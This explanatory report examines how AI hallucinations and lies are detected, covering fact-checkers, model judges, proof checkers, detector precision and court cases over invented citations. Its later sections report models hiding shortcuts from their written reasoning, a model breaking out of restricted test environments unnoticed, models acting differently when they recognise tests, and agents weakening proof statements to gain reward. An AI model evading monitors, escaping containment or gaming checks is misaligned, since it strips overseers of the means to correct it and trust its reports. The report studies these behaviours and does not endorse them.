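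With an agreement rate of 89%, a biography with 40 claims would still have about four disputed verdicts. If the disagreements were independent, only about 1% of such biographies would have none. Checking only the opening isn't enough, because later claims are less often supported. In biographies by GPT-4o, BAFE found support for 97% of the claims in the first sentence and 91% of those in the rest. The researchers attribute the decline mostly to the model running out of facts it knows well, since inserting an error in the first sentence did not make later sentences less accurate.

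Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are also an easy case. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested complete systems on four collections of human-written claims. The systems had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and two collections added a label for conflicting evidence. The last two columns give the results for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, with and without a search.

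| Collection | Random guessing | Best system | Llama, no evidence | Llama, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General claims (AVeriTeC) | 28% | 71% | 64% | 71% |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 33% | 70% | 47% | 47% |
| Social media posts on climate (ClimateCheck) | 35% | 62% | 54% | 35% |
| Other climate claims (ClimateFEVER) | 24% | 45% | 24% | 44% |

On the social media posts, searching reduced Llama's accuracy to the level of random guessing. The search had to match informal posts with 394,269 scientific abstracts, and the best method found only 26% of the relevant ones when it returned 20 abstracts per claim. The irrelevant abstracts apparently misled the model. A leading closed model also did worse with retrieved evidence than without it. The 62% came from a classifier that read only the claim, so it had probably learned which wordings tend to go with which label.

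When the researchers gave two Llama models the correct evidence instead of search results, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, so better searching would help a great deal. Current technology could do better than these figures, since Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the two specialised systems had to use open models and take no more than a minute on each claim. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Two people who relabelled a sample of the errors agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

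### Splitting errors and missing evidence

Mistakes can begin before the search, when a checker splits text into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If a checker rejected only the last claim, the sentence would still score 75%. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", which is trivial, and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no public source could confirm or refute.

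Other sentences lose their main point when a system splits them into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A checker could confirm that Congress impeached Johnson without testing the claim about the precedent. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what each claim refers to. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks the factual elements within each sentence, because full splitting makes results unstable.

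Missing evidence is harder to deal with, because a claim that doesn't appear in a source may be false but may also be true. PerplexityAI listed the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films. Neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the connection, so Min and colleagues treated the claim as an error. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this claim as unsupported because it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

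Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% unresolved. Only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims were contradicted, so an "unsupported" label usually means that the search was inconclusive. That is a reason to look further but weak evidence of a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels with this weakness, because they counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated.

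### Bad sources and misleading citations

A checker can also find evidence that is wrong. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a debut director. Wikipedia made the same statement, citing a news article that didn't support it, while a table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly showed one award. A checker that found only that statement would have accepted the claim. It would also accept a fact invented by a model if it found websites that had copied that fact.

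Checking a citation means finding out whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. A search of a catalogue or database can establish that the work exists, which is enough to catch invented references such as the fictitious cases that lawyers have cited in court. A person or program must then read the work to check the claim against it. PerplexityAI named the baseball player Eric Hacker as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week. Confirming that the Wikipedia page exists would not reveal this error, and nearly every word of the claim would match the page.

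In Min and colleagues' data, the presence of a citation was almost useless for judging whether a sentence was supported. PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. Search-based products have changed since 2023, so the current figures may differ, but readers still have to open the link to know whether the source supports the sentence.

A checker needs up-to-date sources to verify facts that change. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the central bank's latest figure is 5.00%. A checker with that figure would flag the error, but one that found an old news article would confirm it. For private facts, such as the dose a patient received yesterday, a public search will find nothing whether the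 claim is true or false. The checker then needs access to the hospital's records, and its verdict can be no more reliable than they are.

### Models as judges of other models

It is cheaper to skip the search and ask a second model whether a claim is true. Min and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT as the judge:

| Who wrote the biographies | Claims people found supported | ChatGPT, no sources | ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages |
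|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42% | 82% | 48% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 90% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 71% | 75% | 72% |

Even if ChatGPT accepted every supported claim in its own biographies, it must have accepted at least 76% of the unsupported ones to accept 90% overall. For InstructGPT's biographies, the minimum is 69%. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true but missing from Wikipedia, so ChatGPT probably accepted a smaller share of the actual falsehoods. But its much lower ratings when given Wikipedia passages suggest that its memory was unreliable for checking claims. ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than current models, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for them.

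Newer judges often run their own searches. The system in *SAGE* (2026) writes web queries, summarises what it finds and refines its next search. The paper reports that, without reference answers, the system reached "substantial to perfect agreement" with people on several sets of questions. The FIRE system saves money by searching only when the judge's confidence is low. However, if the judge has confidently learned the same error as the writer, FIRE will never look it up.

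Shared errors are the main threat to cross-checking. The share of answers that are wrong and still pass is:

P(writer wrong) × P(judge accepts, given that the writer is wrong)

The second factor can be high even for an accurate judge. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the judge correctly judges 90% of the 1,000. If it errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers, it accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects 80 right ones, so 2.7% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If all 100 of its mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts, it also accepts all 800 right ones, and 11% of the accepted answers are wrong. A test that reported only the judge's accuracy would not show this difference.

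Different models probably make some of the same mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same public text and have trained some on other models' answers. Alpaca learned from InstructGPT's output and Vicuna from ChatGPT's, so either could have picked up the older model's mistakes. EleutherAI's experiment with false denials also suggests that models have similar gaps in their knowledge.

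None of this shows how often two leading models give the same wrong answer. Min and colleagues' figures don't isolate these shared errors, because they also reflect any general tendency of ChatGPT to call claims true. Measuring shared errors would require giving both models the same questions and comparing how often the second accepts the first one's errors with how often it accepts other plausible errors. Agreement between two models is a weaker reason to stop checking than disagreement is to investigate, but cross-checking can still help when the models share some errors. In the example, even the worse judge halved the number of wrong answers.

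### Support for a claim and the model's honesty

An external check can show that a source supports or contradicts a statement, but not whether the model was lying. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text containing intentional or implicit deception. In their example of an incomplete answer, a biography of Mary I of England describes her removal from the line of succession but leaves out how she returned to it and became queen. The biography still has high factual precision, so a writer who wanted to mislead could leave things out in the same way and score well.

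A record of what a model has read can help investigators narrow down why it made a false statement. If an AI agent opened a page giving the target as G12C and then wrote "G12D", ignorance is a less likely explanation. The agent might still have misread the page, so investigators would need to test what it believed before calling the statement a lie.

### Program tests and computer-checked proofs

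A program can often check code and mathematics without a language model's judgment. The simplest method is to run the code and compare its output with the expected result, though a program that passes 1,000 tests may still fail on the next input. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a failed test shows that there is a bug, while a proof makes a claim about every case.

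In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that hallucinations do little harm when models write such proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker would also reject an invalid proof that a model wrote deliberately.

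Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the method's use on 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The checker built into Rocq, a proof language, then verified the proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

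According to Keles, Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. Nobody could read that much, but the checker verifies the proofs, so nobody has to. People must still review the proofs' assumptions, including a mathematical description of the RISC-V processor and of how Linux behaves. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug.

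A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. For example, an online shop's software might accept an order for minus three books and pay the customer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning violations of the often unwritten rules for how software should behave. It notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Even a valid proof that the shop's program never crashes would not rule out this bug.

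A proof checker does not check whether the proved statement is the one people meant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The model translated the claim into formal language but added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal version was provable and a proof checker would be right to accept the proof.

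Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics for a proof system. The system accepted the form of 89.5% of the agent's statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, language models wrote program specifications, and other models judging them missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specification is, but anyone can confirm the 3^x example by hand.

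They note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. The proof checker won't catch this, because a weaker statement can have a valid proof. Even with an honest agent, people have to choose which property to prove. For a queue that several programs use at once, they might want proof that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no program can block the others. A proof that the queue never corrupts memory doesn't show that items leave in the right order.

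## Whether detection gets harder as models become more capable

Researchers have tested most detectors on open models that are much weaker than the ones people now use, so the results may not hold for stronger models. Detection could get harder in three ways: detectors could score worse, people could have to do more work to find each error, or undetected errors could do more harm. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a detector's AUROC can stay the same while most of its flags become false alarms.

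### When errors become rarer

The detector from the earlier example catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers from models that make fewer and fewer errors.

| Share of answers wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
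| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its precision falls because there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more right answers to flag by mistake. If w is the share of answers that are wrong:

precision = 0.8w / (0.8w + 0.1(1 − w))

A person has to check 1.5 flagged answers for each error found when 20% of answers are wrong, but about 7 when 2% are wrong. To keep precision at 67% at the 2% error rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

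The user of the better model is still better off. The detector flags 114 answers instead of 240, and the answers it passes are wrong about 0.5% of the time instead of 5%. The only disadvantage is that checking a flagged answer is less likely to find an error.

Some evidence suggests that errors are becoming rarer. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours later it changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, and it kept revising them. If the detector in the table worked equally well on both models, its precision would fall from 53% on Sol to 26% on Astra using the first pair of figures, and from 45% to 14% using the second.

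But error rates fall only if the questions don't get harder, and people may give a better model harder or longer work. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are wrong, its errors are independent, and each answer contains 40 claims. Then 33% of its answers contain at least one error. A better model that gets 0.5% of its claims wrong but writes reports with 200 claims will make at least one error in 63% of them. In some work, one error is enough to spoil the result. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page from a company that benchmarks AI models, describes a test of legal work that gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

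### How often models guess

Another worry is that stronger models will state their errors more confidently. The best current evidence comes from a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, taken from authoritative academic and industry sources. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined:

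guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis calls this guessing rate the "hallucination rate". The share of all responses that are wrong is a different figure, equal to the guessing rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines the other 15. Its guessing rate is 20/40, or 50%, but only 20% of its responses are wrong. A later model that gets 90 right and 8 wrong and declines 2 has a guessing rate of 80%, although it makes fewer than half as many errors.

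The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and from the benchmark's own page. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked "about" follow from the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The ranges for GPT-6.2 Astra follow from its accuracy, which is the second highest, after Claude Fable 5.2's.

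| Model and effort | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 4–5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% |

These models all date from the same few months, so the spread in their rates, from 4% to 59%, is evidence against a simple link between capability and guessing. Changes over time don't show a clear trend either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but two months later it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Developers'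 choices about training and settings seem to matter more than how much a model knows.

The leading models have also become more reliable overall. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. Every model in the table now gives far more right answers than wrong ones, even though the company has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

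A model with a high guessing rate may still be unsure of its wrong answers and change them when asked again, so uncertainty measures could catch many of them. If a model instead declines to answer whenever it is unsure, its guessing rate falls, and the errors that remain are more likely to be ones it repeats consistently. Uncertainty measures may then score worse at detecting errors, even though the user sees fewer false statements.

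### Detector scores on models of different sizes

Tan and colleagues also found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while errors that a model repeated every time stayed about as common or increased. This could lower a detector's overall score even if the detector worked as well as before on each kind of error. Suppose it catches 90% of varying errors and 10% of repeated ones. If a small model makes 200 varying errors and 50 repeated ones, the detector catches 185 of 250, or 74%. If a larger model makes 40 varying errors and 50 repeated ones, it catches 41 of 90, or 46%.

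Other results are mixed. The SAPLMA probe scored similarly on all four models in the full *OpenHalDet* comparison. Obeso and colleagues found that text written by larger models was harder to judge. Lies told on instruction seem easier to detect in stronger models.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models are better judges of their own limits. Before answering, a model had to decide whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. The researchers then checked the decision by having the model try the question five times. In mathematics, the model counted as able to solve a problem if it got at least one attempt right. In science, where the questions were multiple-choice and easier to guess, it needed at least three.

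The table shows macro F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each of the two decisions and average the two results. A perfect score is 1. The trained models had been through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions.

| Model | Mathematics, untrained | Mathematics, trained | Science, untrained | Science, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
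| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Without training, the larger models were no better at judging their own limits. Training helped every model, but afterwards the largest Qwen model had the lowest macro F1 scores in its family. This may not mean that larger models judge themselves worse, because macro F1 also depends on how common failures are. The detector in the first example would have a macro F1 of 0.83 when 20% of answers are wrong and 0.59 when 2% are, even though its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same. A larger model presumably fails on fewer questions, which could lower its score in the same way.

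The experiment also concerns a model's prediction about itself, whereas most detectors evaluate a finished answer. A better test of scaling would apply the same detectors, questions and labels to a model family ranging from small to leading models. It would report results separately for varying and repeated errors, since their proportions may change with model size.

### What visible reasoning still reveals

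A model's visible reasoning can expose an error that isn't apparent from its answer. If the model writes that it can't recall sotorasib's target and will guess, a reader knows not to trust the confident "G12D" that follows. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for such text to be useful, a person must be able to follow it (legibility), and it must contain all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer (coverage). The paper treats faithfulness, or whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, separately. An argument can be easy to follow and seem complete without being what led to the answer.

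There is good evidence that models now need to write down less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, which includes noticing its mistakes. The institute had predicted such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

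凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, describes how GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

Models' ability to reason without writing out the steps seems to be a side effect of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do more of this when their base versions have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. Some changes in model design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity. But a model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write them when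 it has the chance. OpenAI's researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning reveals. By December, according to 凤凰网, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over reasoning tens of thousands of words long. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

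Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Rewarding only the final answer could have a similar but weaker effect, because the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the answer.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a case that fits this warning. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

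Developers may be able to reverse some of this damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three model organisms whose reasoning had become less useful, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The method needs no labels, but it doesn't check facts. If a model wrongly recalls "G12D" in its reasoning and then answers "G12D", the reasoning is highly informative about the output, but both are wrong.

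If models' reasoning becomes less useful, monitors have to rely more on what models do. AISI tested this with a monitor that saw only a model's actions in simulated, restricted environments. In the weakest environment, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. A newer model, which AISI didn't identify, had a lower success rate of 32%. These results concern forbidden actions, so they are limited evidence about false statements in ordinary answers.

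Losing visible reasoning also affects some errors more than others. A model can recall a drug's target without writing any steps, and reading its reasoning never showed whether the recalled fact was right. In a long calculation, the written steps may be the only place a reader can find a mistake. Written reasoning matters even more for detecting lies, since the judge that Cooney and colleagues tested did little better than chance on models that wrote none.

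### Models that recognise tests

A detector's published score comes from a test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网 reports that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

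Lie detectors are much harder to test if a model is more honest in tests than in ordinary use, because researchers have few real lies to measure a detector on. They also underestimate how often the model lies. Suppose an auditor finds that a model lies in 0.1% of test answers and uses the detector from the first example. If the rate in ordinary use were also 0.1%, a flagged answer would have a 0.8% chance of being a lie, and the auditor might reasonably ignore it. If the rate in ordinary use were 2%, the chance would be 14%.

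A model might also lie more in a test because it treats the scenario as fiction, as Smith and colleagues suspected of Gemini. A detector that does well on these role-played lies may miss lies meant to deceive.

Still, a model can consider that a conversation might be a test without acting differently because of it. The 96% figure also comes from one model in one set of tests. To measure the effect on detectors, researchers would need to compare the same model's answers in recognisable tests and in realistic work, with equally reliable labels for both.

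Recognising a test matters less for honest mistakes, because it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It might still affect whether the model guesses, if training has taught it that tests reward guessing. A model could also have memorised published test questions, but AA-Omniscience shows little sign of this. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

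### Questions without a known answer

AA-Omniscience has a reference answer for every question, but as models improve, people are likely to ask them more questions whose answers aren't in any reference work. A chemist might ask which of several untested compounds will bind to a newly discovered KRAS mutation, and only an experiment could show whether the model's answer is right.

A detector can still score that answer. If the model names the same compound ten times, for example, the semantic entropy is 0. But nobody knows how often answers with that score are wrong, because measuring this would require a collection of similar questions with known results. Researchers could use older questions of the same kind, but they would have to assume that the detector works equally well on new ones.

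A further difficulty is that a probe may have learned to detect common belief as well as truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann warned. Such a probe might flag a correct prediction about the new mutation as false because no textbook contains it. This problem would matter more as models produced new findings more often.

Some new answers are easy to check. A proof checker can verify a new formal proof, and a laboratory can test a prediction about a compound, though the result may take months. For a legal strategy or an economic forecast, there may be no quick test, and experts help less when the work goes beyond what they can judge. Without labels showing which of these answers are correct, it is also hard to measure how much worse detectors perform on them.

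### Whether the remaining errors do more harm

In the first example, the number of missed errors fell from 40 to 4 as the model improved. The total harm would rise only if each missed error did more than ten times as much damage. This could happen if people give better models more responsibility. According to AISI's primer, the potential harm from an AI agent grows with its access and the stakes of its task. A doctor who reads "G12D" in a chat can still look it up before prescribing, but an agent that selects patients for a trial might apply the same error to hundreds of records before anyone notices.

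That argument is plausible, but the detector experiments don't test it. They count a wrong film director and a wrong dose as one error each, so a lower error rate doesn't show whether serious errors have become rarer.

A newer model can also leave out key facts more often than an older one. Artificial Analysis found that this was why GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software. Systems that check each claim separately can miss such omissions.

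## Why the final check falls to people: field cases and professional duties

Court rules, professional guidance and the EU's AI Act all give people the job of checking what AI systems produce. The argument for this has three premises:

1. No automatic detector is reliable enough to certify an answer by itself.
2. Detectors depend on labels and thresholds that people set.
3. Someone has to answer for the result, and a program can't.

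The premises of the argument for human checking are largely right. They support the conclusion that a person has to answer for how the checking works and deal with whatever software can't settle, but not that somebody must read every answer.

### Testing the premises

Whether a detector is reliable enough depends on what the answer is for. When 10% of answers are wrong, about 2.4% of the answers that pass the detector in the earlier example are still wrong. That error rate is acceptable for someone choosing a film but not for an oncologist choosing a drug. The first premise holds for high-stakes answers in ordinary language. No method did well everywhere in the side-by-side tests, and Obeso and colleagues don't consider their own probes ready for practical use. Proof checkers are the main exception, but a person still has to confirm that the proved statement is the one people meant.

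The second premise is also well supported, but it doesn't show that a person has to check each answer. Researchers decide which answers to label as hallucinations, and Cooney and colleagues showed how much a probe's catch rate can depend on how researchers set its threshold. They also have to judge whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm. But people make all these choices before the detector runs, just as they decide how sensitive a smoke alarm should be before they rely on it.

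A court can't fine a language model or suspend it from practice. A client who loses a case because of an invented precedent can seek redress only from a person or an organisation. But whoever is responsible for an error doesn't have to be the one who checks for it. A company could promise to compensate its customers, buy insurance and have nobody check the answers. Responsibility gives someone a reason to check only when checking costs less than the errors it would prevent.

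### Better checkers and convenient scapegoats

One objection to leaving the final check to people is that software is clearly better at answering some questions. A program can look up every citation in a brief to see whether the court decisions exist, however many there are. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about hallucinated material, and he has built an automated reference checker based on it. SAFE, the fact-checking system that uses Google, was usually right when it disagreed with crowd workers.

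But Song and colleagues found that a search often leaves a claim unresolved. Someone then has to decide whether to search further, drop the claim or accept the risk. The objection therefore supports changing what people do. Software can make the routine comparisons, while people handle the unresolved claims and check a sample of what the software passed. Without that sample, nobody would notice if the software kept making the same mistake.

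The other objection is that a named person may only take the blame. Signing a document without the time, sources or authority to check it does not make it more accurate. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes such a case in Delaware, where a brief contained legal authorities invented by AI. The local lawyer on the team said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

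In that case, adding a third lawyer's name to the brief did not lead to another check. This is a serious objection to arrangements that only name someone as responsible. It is weaker when that person could easily have found the error, as most of the lawyers in Charlotin's list probably could have.

### Invented cases in court

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

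Some lawyers still use a model to check its own output. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the brief were still misrepresented or missing from the cited decisions. The judge imposed a $1,000 fine and ordered a three-hour course.

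Charlotin's list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The list had 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, gaining about five entries a day in both periods. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

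Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. Lawyers were involved in 587 of them: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. Another 885, or 59%, involved only people representing themselves, to whom lawyers' professional rules don't apply. The list includes warnings as well as punishments. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and ordered a fine or other payment in 158, with a median of $3,000.

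Most entries concern citations, but models invent other things too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony. Someone has to compare the brief with the trial record to find that error, because a program that looks up citations would miss it. A court also can't always count on the other side to notice. The law firm Steptoe reports that in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed briefs with invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

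These counts can't show how often lawyers file invented material. A decision reaches the list only if somebody notices the problem and a judge writes about it:

entries = (AI-assisted filings) × (share with invented material) × (share of those that lead to a decision)

If 1% of 100,000 such filings contained invented material and 20% of those led to a decision, the list would gain 200 entries. It would gain the same number from 20,000 filings if the percentages were 2% and 50%. Nobody knows the number of filings or either percentage, so the jump from 14 cases involving American lawyers to 207 could reflect wider use of AI, more careless use, or judges who had learned what to look for.

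The list also doesn't measure how well checking works, because it includes only filings in which the author's check failed or never happened. A lawyer who finds an invented case before filing leaves no public record.

### One case from filing to sanction

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, covers one such case in detail in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a disciplinary order of 3 June 2026. Three people had asked the court to review the denial of their asylum claims.

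The asylum seekers' lawyer filed an opening brief citing two decisions that don't exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", each with a volume and page number. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Counsel, We're Having a Hard Time Believing That* (2025) reports that the brief also twice attributed quotations to opinions that didn't contain them. The lawyers filed a motion to correct the brief without disclosing that AI was involved. The judges asked about the citations at oral argument on 20 October 2025 and ruled for the asylum seekers on 4 November.

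According to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the two lawyers blamed typographical mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI had produced the errors. They eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission and that they hadn't checked the citations themselves before filing. The AI Incident Database (2026) adds that the brief writers were unlicensed.

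The court found that at every step after the first filing, the lawyers had "knowingly or recklessly made false statements". It fined each of them $2,500, suspended both from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised in the motion to correct.

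Both lawyers deserved the blame, because either could have looked up the two decisions and neither did. The case also shows how a hallucination can lead the people who relied on it to act dishonestly, and no detector applied to the model would find that dishonesty.

### The duty to verify

American lawyers already had a duty to make sure the authorities they cite are real. A federal court said in *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026) that the duty is the same whether or not a lawyer uses AI. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) for using AI to draft much or all of a brief, failing to verify it, and then being less than forthcoming about it.

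The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in 2024, applies existing professional rules to generative AI (GAI). As Vaquill quotes it, lawyers who manage a firm "must establish clear policies" on the use of these tools, and how much verification a lawyer needs to do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Lawyers can therefore check a list of suggested arguments less closely than a list of precedents, but the opinion sets no minimum level of checking.

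Newer rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered a special certificate for AI use throughout its courts but decided against it. A certificate reminds lawyers of the duty, but someone who signs a brief without reading it could do the same with the certificate.

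Lawyers still need to check the output of AI tools designed for them. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they search for documents before answering. The tools may have improved since then, but in an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, part of the Westlaw legal research service, and the court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted providers.

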